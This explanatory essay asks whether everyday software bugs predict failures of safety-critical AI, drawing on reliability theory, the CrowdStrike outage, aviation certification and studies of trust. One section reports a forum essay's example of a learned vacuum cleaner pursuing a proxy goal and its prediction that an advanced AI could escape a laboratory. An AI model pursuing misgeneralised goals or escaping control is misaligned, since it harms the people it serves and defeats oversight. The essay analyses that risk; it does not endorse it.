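# When everyday software bugs do and do not predict failures of safety-critical AI

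## Consumer software, certified software and learned models

Software runs printers and phones, but also aircraft controls, infusion pumps and parts of cars. Most people know the first kind from daily use and hardly know the second. Some newer safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, depend on machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a person wrote. People draw conclusions about safety-critical systems from their experience of apps crashing, and some of these conclusions are better than others.

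People do judge safety-critical AI by their experience with everyday technology. A typical argument is that a self-driving car cannot be safe because my printer never works. In late 2021, *A survey of UK public attitudes*, from the university research project Driverless Futures?, asked 4,860 people what first came to mind when they heard the term "self-driving vehicles". One replied that "technology (especially computers) often goes wrong", and about 11% raised reliability without prompting, usually by talking about machines failing. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) argue that people understand an unfamiliar technology through what they already know. In their survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries, those who were more optimistic about technology in general also thought better of driverless cars. This is only a correlation,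 but it is consistent with their argument.

How well a printer's failures predict a car's depends on why the printer fails. If it fails because nobody knows how to write a large program without defects, that is some evidence that the car will fail too, since the carmaker's programmers don't know how either. If it fails because the manufacturer saw no profit in another six months of work on a cheap device, that is mostly evidence of how much the manufacturer was willing to spend on printers. A carmaker that fears recalls and lawsuits has different incentives. The kind of failure matters too. A printer that drops off the wireless network is more like a car that won't start in the driveway than a car that hits someone. Predicting lethal failures from annoying ones requires a reason to think that they share causes.

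One printer is an anecdote, and people tend to overweight anecdotes. Collins's *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan in which participants chose a treatment for a made-up disease, knowing the success rates and having read about one patient. When that patient had done well, 90% of participants chose a treatment that worked nine times in ten, but only 39% chose it when the patient had done badly.

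### Faults, errors and failures

The word "bug" can mean either a defect in a program or the program's misbehavior, but engineers use separate terms. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a defect in the design, the code or (in a machine-learned system) the training. A fault lies dormant until something activates it, and many errors never lead to a failure.

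Suppose the printer's software reserves space for only 100 characters of a document's name. This fault has been there since the printer left the factory. When a student sends a file with a 130-character name, the extra characters overwrite the number of copies to print. The wrong number is an error. If the student cancels the job, nobody learns of it. Otherwise the error leads to a failure when the printer starts printing 8,000 copies.

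A specification states explicitly what a system must do, so that people can check the system's behaviour against it. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, because the specification may omit a situation that later arises or prescribe the wrong response to it. According to *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, such flaws cause failures far more often than simple coding mistakes do, and the failures are often more serious.

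Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate, because the inputs it receives from the world vary randomly and some of them trigger faults. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, make this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concede that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that any faults are present from the start.

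Butler and Finelli let *p* be the chance that a single input produces a failure, and *K* the number of inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). For small *p* this is very close to 1 − e^(−*Kpt*), the formula for a component with a constant failure rate of *Kp* per hour. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 36,000 an hour. If one input in a billion makes it fail, it fails about 0.000036 times per hour, or once in roughly 28,000 hours. That rate would be excellent for a printer but is far too high for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight would require *p* to be about 3 in 10^15.

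Two cautions apply to such numbers. First, rates per hour, per mile and per demand (each occasion on which someone calls on the system) are different quantities, and converting one into another requires knowing how heavily people use the system. Second, *p* depends on the program's surroundings as well as on the program itself. Engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets, with their frequencies, its *operational profile*. The model assumes that *p* stays constant, but it may change with real inputs. For example, a car in fog receives thousands of foggy images in a row. A system with a good record can also fail under a new profile. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket, as the National Research Council recounts, but the system failed catastrophically when engineers reused the software on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the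 flight no longer held.

### Three classes of software

Consumer software is software that companies sell or give to the public, release quickly and fix through updates, with little liability for faults. In 2007, the National Research Council found that Apple and Adobe licensed programs "as is" and "with all faults", while Microsoft promised that its software would work substantially as described for 90 days.

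Certified software is software that a regulator or other authority has approved for a safety-critical use, based on evidence required by a standard. *Assurance* is the work behind that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define it as justifying the claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. For the most critical systems, "rarely" typically means less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot support such a claim, so developers must also show that they have an almost complete understanding of how the system works.

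A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that training on data has set. The table compares the three in outline.

| | Consumer software | Certified software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specified** | Lists of features, with few explicit promises to the buyer | Written requirements that single out dangerous failures and say how rare they must be | Examples of right answers, or a score to raise; often no full statement of correct behaviour |
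| **Built** | Programmers write code | Programmers write code and keep records that tie it to the requirements | People choose the data and the training method; training sets the numbers |
| **Checked** | Tests before release; users find much of the rest | Tests plus analysis of the design, with outside review | Scores on examples held back from training |
| **Released** | Quickly and often | After approval of the evidence | Under the rules for the product that contains it |
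| **Repaired** | An update | A change that may reopen the evidence | More training, or extra rules around the model |

The three categories are defined in different ways. Consumer and certified software differ in their use and the evidence behind them, though they may share programming languages and even code. Learned models are distinguished by how they are made, so one can be part of a photo app or a car. Whether a learned model could be certified is disputed.

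Software built for the uses in one column is sometimes put to those in another. In September 1997 a software failure caused the propulsion system of the American warship USS *Yorktown* to fail. An engineer with the Navy's Atlantic fleet blamed the way the builders had fitted an off-the-shelf operating system into the ship, without enough separation between its parts. The sceptic with the printer is right that consumer software is sometimes used where consumer reliability is unacceptable.

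### How training makes a model

A learned model is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, billions of them in large models. The numbers start out random, so the first answers are random too. To teach a model to spot pedestrians, a training program feeds in a photograph that a person has labelled, runs the calculation, and measures how far the answer is from the label. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number would have improved the answer, and adjusts all the numbers accordingly. It repeats this over millions of examples until the answers are mostly right. Language models, which power chatbots, are first trained in a similar way to predict the next piece of a text, then trained further to give answers that people prefer. Developers usually freeze the numbers before releasing a model.

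A learned model that drives a car has no line of code telling it to brake for a child. Programmers can often trace a conventional program's failure to particular lines and correct them, but a model's failure may have no comparable source. If few of the training photographs showed people at night, for example, the fault lies in the data and its effects are spread over millions of numbers in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its workings stay opaque, the model does not support the understanding that certification has traditionally relied on.

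The vocabulary of faults and failures still applies to learned models. Like a printer driver, a trained model with fixed parameters does not wear out, and it has a failure rate for the same reason a printer driver does. Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult, because nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian". Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by counting departures from behaviour that people implicitly expect as well as from specified behaviour.

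A learned model is different from a program that a learned model wrote. A language model asked for a program that calculates drug doses produces ordinary code, which engineers can read, test and analyse line by line. Once that code is running in a drug pump, the language model is no longer involved. The code may contain more or fewer faults than a careful person's, but whether it belongs with consumer or certified software depends on the evidence behind it. In a pedestrian detector, by contrast, the model itself runs many times a second while the car moves. Some products combine the two, using AI-written code that calls a model as it runs.

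The distinction affects which everyday mishaps are relevant. If a chatbot writes a broken spreadsheet macro, its user learns something about how well that chatbot programs, but little about how a self-driving car brakes. A more relevant comparison appears in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator. The article compares the nonsense that language models produce with cars that brake for a shadow, and argues that neither system understands its situation. Both systems are learned models, but the argument still has to show that what holds for text also holds for camera images.

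### The reference class problem

Predicting a new case from the record of similar ones is often a good idea, and people do it too little. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate this with a textbook he was writing with colleagues, a story he retold in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He asked everyone in the group to write down how long the book would take, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could not think of one that had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's group took eight years, Collins reports, and nobody ever used the book.

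Kahneman called estimating from the details of the plan the inside view, and estimating from the results of similar past cases the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. AI developers who dismiss the whole history of software might be making the same mistake.

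The outside view needs a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to make the prediction, and choosing one can be hard. In a 2003 article that Collins quotes, Lovallo and Kahneman imagine a manager planning a chemical plant with a new processing technology. The obvious class is existing plants that make the same chemical, but plants that were the first to use some other new technology may be a better guide, because newness may matter more than the product. A self-driving car fits even more classes. It runs on software, like a printer, it is a safety-critical vehicle under computer control, like an airliner, and it uses learned models, like an app that labels photos.

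One case belongs to many classes with different records, and those records do not determine which class to use. Philosophers have worried about this problem since John Venn in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. It arises when probability is defined as frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations, including probability as a degree of belief, face versions of it as well.

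Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a stock example about whether a man named Alfred paid to enter a rodeo. Of everyone there, 99% did not pay, but the share was only 10% among former Boy Scouts and a third among Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout present, so the narrowest class that fits him has no record from which to estimate. A new kind of safety-critical system presents much the same problem because it has no failure record of its own.

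Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. If two forecasting models disagree about a large number of people, the actual outcomes for those people will be evidence against at least one of the models, and its makers can correct it. This method does not work for single cases. Whether a learned model can ever be safe enough to drive looks like a single case, but a fleet's crash rate per million miles does not look like one once the fleet has driven enough miles.

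For the single case, Kahneman's advice in the interview was to try several classes and, if their records disagree, to think harder. Here they disagree badly. Thinking harder mostly means asking what produced each record, and whether the same causes are at work in the new system. People who have done so have ended up with four different views:

- Everyday bugs are a warning about AI, because the failures people see come from an inability to build complex software properly, and learned models inherit it.
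- Consumer software is buggy because correctness costs more than its buyers will pay, so its record shows little about systems whose makers do pay.
- Learned models are a class of their own, and neither the printer's bad record nor the airliner's good one carries over to them.
- A system should stand or fall by its own record in use, whatever class it belongs to.

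## The view that everyday bugs are a warning about AI

People who hold this view take a crashing app as evidence that nobody knows how to build complex software without serious faults, and they expect learned models to be at least as bad. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the case at length. Its argument does not depend on AI being smart or sentient. It treats AI models as software products whose "functionality is revolutionary, while their reliability is abysmal". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

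- Programmers can read, test and patch ordinary code, and they still ship serious faults.
- The makers of a learned model are worse placed to do all three.
- So learned models will probably have more serious faults than ordinary programs do.

According to the essay, any decent program has thousands of lines or more, and any line may contain a mistake that crashes the program or makes a number wrong by orders of magnitude. Companies often spend hundreds of thousands of dollars reviewing and testing the programs behind critical infrastructure, and those programs still malfunction.

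Learned models have problems similar to those of ordinary software, but under different names. Attackers can craft an input that a model misreads, called an adversarial example, much as hackers exploit flaws in programs. Models also behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, which is comparable to a bug in a program. A client who explains a job badly gets the wrong program, and developers who train a model on an imperfect measure of success may similarly get one that pursues the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

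In the essay's example, developers train a robot vacuum cleaner to remove dust, and in the training rooms it does. But it has actually learned to get as much dirt as possible into its bag, so in a real home it knocks over the potted plants and vacuums up the soil. The developers can retrain it in rooms with potted plants, but they can't be sure they haven't missed something else. Ordinary software has this problem too, since a specification can also leave something out.

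The word "nuclear" in the title refers to the stakes. Engineers build reactors on well-understood theory and stress-test every component, while AI developers have no comparable theory of why their models work. The essay also predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI could escape from a laboratory and kill millions of people. The argument about cars and hospitals does not depend on this prediction, which requires further assumptions about what such an AI could do.

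In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare advanced AI to three harder engineering problems: space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs; nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can outpace the operators; and computer security, where attackers hunt for the one input that the programmer did not think of. These are better comparisons than a printer because cheapness does not explain the failures. A space agency that loses a probe has usually spent years and a great deal of money trying to prevent the loss.

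### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

The economist Robin Hanson, however, thinks that owners test almost all of today's computer systems very well, and he assumed that the owners of a possible future AI would do the same. Critics of this assumption can point to two bugs that remained in much of the internet for years.

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, the encryption library that most of the internet used. A computer could test its connection to a server by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Nobody reported the fault for about two years.

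Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, was worse in some ways. Log4j is a library that programs use to record events. If the text it recorded contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would fetch a program from an address in the text and run it. On some servers, an attacker could take control by typing a line into a chat window. The flaw lasted about seven years, from version 2.0 to 2.14, and nearly every cloud provider had it somewhere in its systems.

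Anyone could have read the source code of either library, so readable code is clearly not enough. But only one or two people maintained OpenSSL, which suggests that the trouble was partly a lack of money, not a lack of know-how. This weakens the claim that programmers are simply unable to do better. It also weakens the reply that people will pay for reliability wherever failures are expensive, because payment companies and cloud providers depended on OpenSSL and still left its maintenance to one or two people.

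### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 a fault in CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Falcon monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early while the computer boots. Running in the kernel lets Falcon monitor almost everything that happens on the machine, but a crash there takes down the whole machine.

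CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules as data files, which change what Falcon looks for without changing its code. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file listed 21 input values for these rules, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

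Nothing went wrong for months because Falcon never needed the missing value. For each value, a rule can either require something specific or contain a wildcard, which accepts anything. All 12 cases in CrowdStrike's automated tests had a wildcard in the twenty-first position, as did the rules the company sent to customers in March and April.

CrowdStrike sent out two more rules at 04:09 UTC on Friday, 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One of them set a specific requirement for the twenty-first value. A separate checking program had approved that rule because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first value, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

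CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its usual number of Windows machines were back online.

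Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banking and healthcare among the services affected. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, called off non-urgent operations and appointments for the day. The ordinary Windows computers that airlines and hospitals use for jobs such as scheduling crews and looking up patients' records failed, but the software that flies the aircraft kept working.

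The outage supports part of the sceptic's case. Falcon was commodity software that no aviation or medical regulator had approved as safety-critical, yet airlines and hospitals could not work normally without the computers it ran on. Each new version of Falcon is certified through a Microsoft testing programme, but the tests use the rule files that exist at the time. CrowdStrike could still change the certified program's behaviour by sending it data, and the faulty file came months after the tests.

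It is weaker evidence that programmers *cannot* do better. CrowdStrike probably tested more than a printer company would, but routine measures would have prevented the disaster. Within six days its programmers had added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, so that a bad version would hit few customers. It started doing the same with the rule files only after the outage, presumably because it had wanted to respond to new attacks quickly. Heartbleed, a decade earlier, had also involved reading past the end of a piece of data, and programmers knew how to prevent that mistake long before either incident.

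### Does the argument carry over to learned models?

The obvious objection is that consumer software is buggy because its makers have little reason to spend more on it. One reader of the LessWrong essay brought up the Space Shuttle's software, whose makers put great effort into the specification before they wrote the code and a lot more into testing it afterwards.

I don't need to settle how good the Shuttle's software was to see a gap in this objection.

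The Shuttle's makers spent their money on writing a detailed specification and checking code against it. The developers of a pedestrian detector cannot do either in the same way. A bigger budget would buy them more data and more tests, but not a full specification or readable code. So even if budgets explain most everyday bugs, learned models could still be hard to make reliable. The argument depends mainly on the claim that their developers are less able to find and repair faults.

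The essay overstates that claim when it describes models as software that developers cannot test or patch. Developers routinely test models, often on far more examples than a programmer would write by hand, and they can change a model by training it further, as the vacuum cleaner's developers do. They mainly lack a way to predict, by inspecting a model, how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

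This makes it harder to show that a model is reliable, but it doesn't make the model unreliable. Nobody can read a human driver's brain line by line either. In a comment on another essay, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a reader estimates that human drivers crash very roughly once per 100,000 miles, and self-driving cars about as often. A mile of road contains several curves and other hazards, so both crash at something like one hazard in a million. If these loose figures are even close, an opaque system can have a low failure rate.

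The essay that prompted the comment gives good records less weight. It argues that society will rely on AI more than on any earlier technology, and should therefore demand more reliability than any earlier technology has achieved. A perfect record would be necessary but not sufficient, because the situations AI has met so far are a tiny fraction of those it will meet. This is a reasonable worry about a system that runs a power grid, but it concerns how much evidence to demand and doesn't provide an estimate of how often the system will fail.

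The argument from everyday bugs therefore supports a more modest conclusion than its proponents draw. It gives good reason to expect that developers will know less about the faults in a learned model than about those in a well-built conventional program, but weaker reason to expect more dangerous failures per mile or per patient. This may still be enough for a regulator to refuse approval, since approval depends on evidence.

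### How people generalise from the errors they see

Most people who distrust a self-driving car because of their printer have seen one machine make mistakes and come to trust another less, without going through an argument like this. Psychologists have studied how well people adjust their trust after seeing mistakes, but mostly by asking them to predict a system's performance from its own earlier mistakes, which is a much smaller inference than from a printer to a car.

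In two experiments, participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid that sometimes erred. Compared with participants whose aid had failed only on hard trials, those whose aid had made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more, even on the hard trials, and their overall performance suffered as a result. It made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

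One reason people see everyday bugs as a warning about AI is that mistakes on easy tasks are easy to notice. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a paper on how the brain responds to errors by automated systems, makes this point. It also describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure someone sees has a lasting influence on how they treat the system. Another reason is that people judge machines as they would judge people, and a person who can't add probably can't do calculus. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people predict an AI's performance from how hard a task is for humans, even where the two are unrelated. This can lead them to use AI too much or too little.

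A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the expected penalty for easy mistakes. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

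These participants may have reacted too little to the number of errors. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, a bidder interested only in the average payoff would have offered 45, 35 and 25 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, but it does not suggest that they overreacted to a few mistakes.

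People may be harsher when lives are at stake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. They gave it about 95 points when it found everyone, but about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. They minded less when it missed someone very briefly. These ratings do not show whether a human train driver would have seen the people the AI missed, though a low rating seems fair for a system that overlooks a person by a railway line.

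People made that comparison with humans badly in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a well-known set of five studies with 2,367 participants. The task was to predict either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants saw the model's results, some saw the results of human forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

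In every study, the model was more accurate than the human forecasters, who made 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human forecaster after seeing the human's larger errors.

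In the largest study, even participants who had seen the model make errors overestimated it. They expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had seen no forecasts expected about 30. The model got 6 right. Seeing the errors gave people a more accurate view of the model but led them to make worse bets, because the alternative was a human who got about 2 right. Someone who has watched software fail for twenty years may likewise have a realistic opinion of software and still be wrong to prefer a human driver.

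The studies also don't show that people avoid algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers cite the work of Dietvorst and colleagues as if it showed this, when that work is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

People can also make the opposite mistake with language models and trust a system too much because they have seen it succeed. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

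For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small program on these judgements to predict when people would. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people who see a model fail a basic question about colours expect less of it on a complex chemistry question, but a right answer about colours hardly raises their expectations. The printer sceptic similarly gives more weight to a failure at something simple than to a success.

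The researchers next compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. GPT-4, then one of the strongest, scored highest when trusting a wrong answer was treated as no worse than distrusting a right one. It scored lowest when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as heavily, as it might for someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it. On a scale from zero to one, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored 0.392. The gap is small and all eight models are now old, but a plausible explanation is that people are impressed by a stronger model's many correct answers and then trust it on questions that it gets wrong.

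Part of the problem is that people expect an AI's performance on one task to predict its performance on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they keep expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. Llama-2, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, correctly tracked the positions of three players in a football match as they swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identically worded question about the same players, but it got that question wrong.

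## The view that consumer software is buggy because correctness costs too much

People who hold this view think apps crash a lot because buyers won't pay for more reliable ones, not because programmers can't write them. *Why software has bugs*, a short essay, says that modern software contains bugs "because bugs aren't the problem". It argues that programmers can write bug-free code, but the extra time and money would rarely pay off. Where mistakes are expensive, it says, people pay to avoid them. Its main example is computer processors. Their makers spend vast amounts on mathematical checks of the design, and a chip with about a billion transistors usually works.

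*The Economics of Software Correctness*, from the makers of the testing tool Hypothesis, applies the same reasoning to NASA. A bug there can waste billions of dollars and years of work and kill many people, so extensive checking is well worth the money. Most other programmers use the much cheaper method of releasing the program and waiting for users to find the bugs. The software engineer Shaw (2026) argues more generally in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that handling a failure, or even ignoring it, often costs less than preventing it.

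If this is right, a crashing app tells a passenger very little about an aircraft.

### Do people buy correctness where it matters?

*Why software has bugs* exaggerates how correct expensive products are. It asks when the reader last heard of a bug in a car's software, but carmakers now regularly recall cars to fix software, and processor makers publish lists of known errors in their chips. These products could still have far fewer bugs than a printer.

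A bigger problem is that those who pay for reliability often don't benefit from it. Suppose a bug wastes one minute a year for each of 100,000 printer owners. Together they lose about 1,700 hours, and a programmer might fix the bug in 100. The fix is clearly worth making, but the manufacturer gains nothing from it unless buyers notice, and they usually can't. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, complains that many companies withhold even basic information about the number and severity of their products' defects.

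Rare disasters are even harder for a market to price. A hospital can't tell from experience whether an infusion pump will kill one patient in a million or one in a hundred million, so a manufacturer that skips safety work may look as good as its competitors for years. Regulators therefore have to supply much of the pressure to make software safe, but a lot of software that lives depend on faces little regulation.

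Medical devices are a good test of this view, because failures can kill and the buyers are professionals. According to Jackson, manufacturers had to recall 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators between 1990 and 2000 because of faulty software. In 2001 a radiotherapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses because its software was badly engineered, although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it. Rushby, in *Explaining Software Certification*, thinks certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, but maybe not so well for medical devices. High stakes do not guarantee careful software, so someone judging an AI system in a hospital should ask who checked it and what they could refuse to approve, as well as how much harm a failure could do.

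### How flight software wins approval

Aviation offers the strongest support for the economic view. Developers usually seek approval for aircraft software by following guidelines called DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012. Regulators certify a whole aircraft or engine rather than the software alone, and the software's developer supplies part of the evidence.

Reverse thrust slows an airliner after landing by redirecting the engines' thrust forwards. When a supplier writes a function that decides whether the aircraft may use it, engineers first ask what happens if the function goes wrong. If it blocks reverse thrust on the runway, the aircraft takes longer to stop. If it allows reverse thrust in the air, the pilots may lose control. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

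| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate of that effect, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 66 | Every condition, shown to affect the result on its own |
| **B** | A large loss of safety margin; the crew may not cope | 1 in 10 million | 65 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
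| **C** | A significant loss of safety margin or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | Every statement |
| **D** | A slight loss of safety margin | Higher | 28 | No set coverage |
| **E** | None | No limit | 0 | No set coverage |

The reverse-thrust function is at level A. The engineers next write requirements, starting with a general one (no reverse thrust in the air) and working down to one that a programmer can implement: allow reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels on at least one side are turning. The code might be a single line:

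`allow = lever and (left_wheels or right_wheels)`

The developer must then trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose a programmer has left in a shortcut that lets mechanics run the reversers while the aircraft is parked. No requirement mentions it, so the tracing exposes it. The developer must delete the shortcut or write a requirement for it and show that it can't activate in flight.

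Testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code they have exercised. Level A demands a standard called modified condition/decision coverage, in which each condition must change the result while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
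| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", tests 1 and 4 would fail. A single test with the lever pulled and all the wheels turning would run every statement but would not reveal the mistake.

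Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that this rule, besides making testing thorough, requires the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, because otherwise testers couldn't use them to reach every branch. It also exposes any code the testers can't reach. But Jackson calls the rule extremely costly and says that studies have yet to establish its benefits.

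People other than the developers must do some of the checks. In the United States, manufacturers' own engineers, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), do much of the oversight. This looks like a conflict of interest, though these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

DO-178C also lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a contract for a function, stating what must be true of its output whenever its inputs meet certain conditions, and a program tries to prove that the code always satisfies the contract. Proof is most useful for functions that read inputs such as speeds and angles, which have too many combinations to test. Three yes-or-no inputs have only eight combinations, so a tester could try them all and a proof would add little. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus used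 such proofs for parts of the software on its A380 and A350, with less effort overall than testing each function.

Even so, projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, according to Moy and Ledinot. No printer company would spend that much. A company building a learned model couldn't simply use the same verification methods, because the model has no line of code like the one above to trace to a requirement.

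### What the extra money has bought

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the classic example of nearly error-free code. The journalist Charles Fishman profiled the team in 1996 in *They Write the Right Stuff*. The program had about 420,000 lines, and its last three versions had one known error each. Fishman gave a figure of 5,000 errors for a commercial program of similar complexity. About 260 people worked on the shuttle software, at a cost of $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line per year. The comparison with commercial software is loose, but the gap is so wide that it would still be large if the commercial figure were far off.

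That team had one customer and one kind of vehicle, and it made changes very slowly. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, allow a cleaner comparison because several do the same job. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in C. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning.

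One compiler, CompCert, did much better. Its developers had proved mathematically that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The Utah team found a few mistakes in the unproved parts, and the developers fixed them. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no wrong translations in the proved part. The ordinary compilers were neither cheap nor neglected, and millions of programmers depended on them. So ordinary effort and heavy use had left the kind of faults that proof removed. But CompCert's output ran slower than the best ordinary compilers' output, and most programmers preferred speed.

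The clearest example of how much work proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet its specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that others could reuse. They thought the proof for a second kernel would take only about six. At the original rate, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,300 person-years, and probably more, because large programs have more parts that can interfere with each other. The seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

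These cases refute the claim that nobody can write software without serious faults. They are weaker evidence that consumer software lacks only money, because all three programs had precise specifications and a fairly narrow job, and most apps have neither.

### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

People often cite the record of passenger aircraft as proof that certification works. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still report no recorded commercial crashes attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Moy and Ledinot make the narrower claim that no deaths since 1992 have been attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly.

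The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why the difference matters. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots eventually lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

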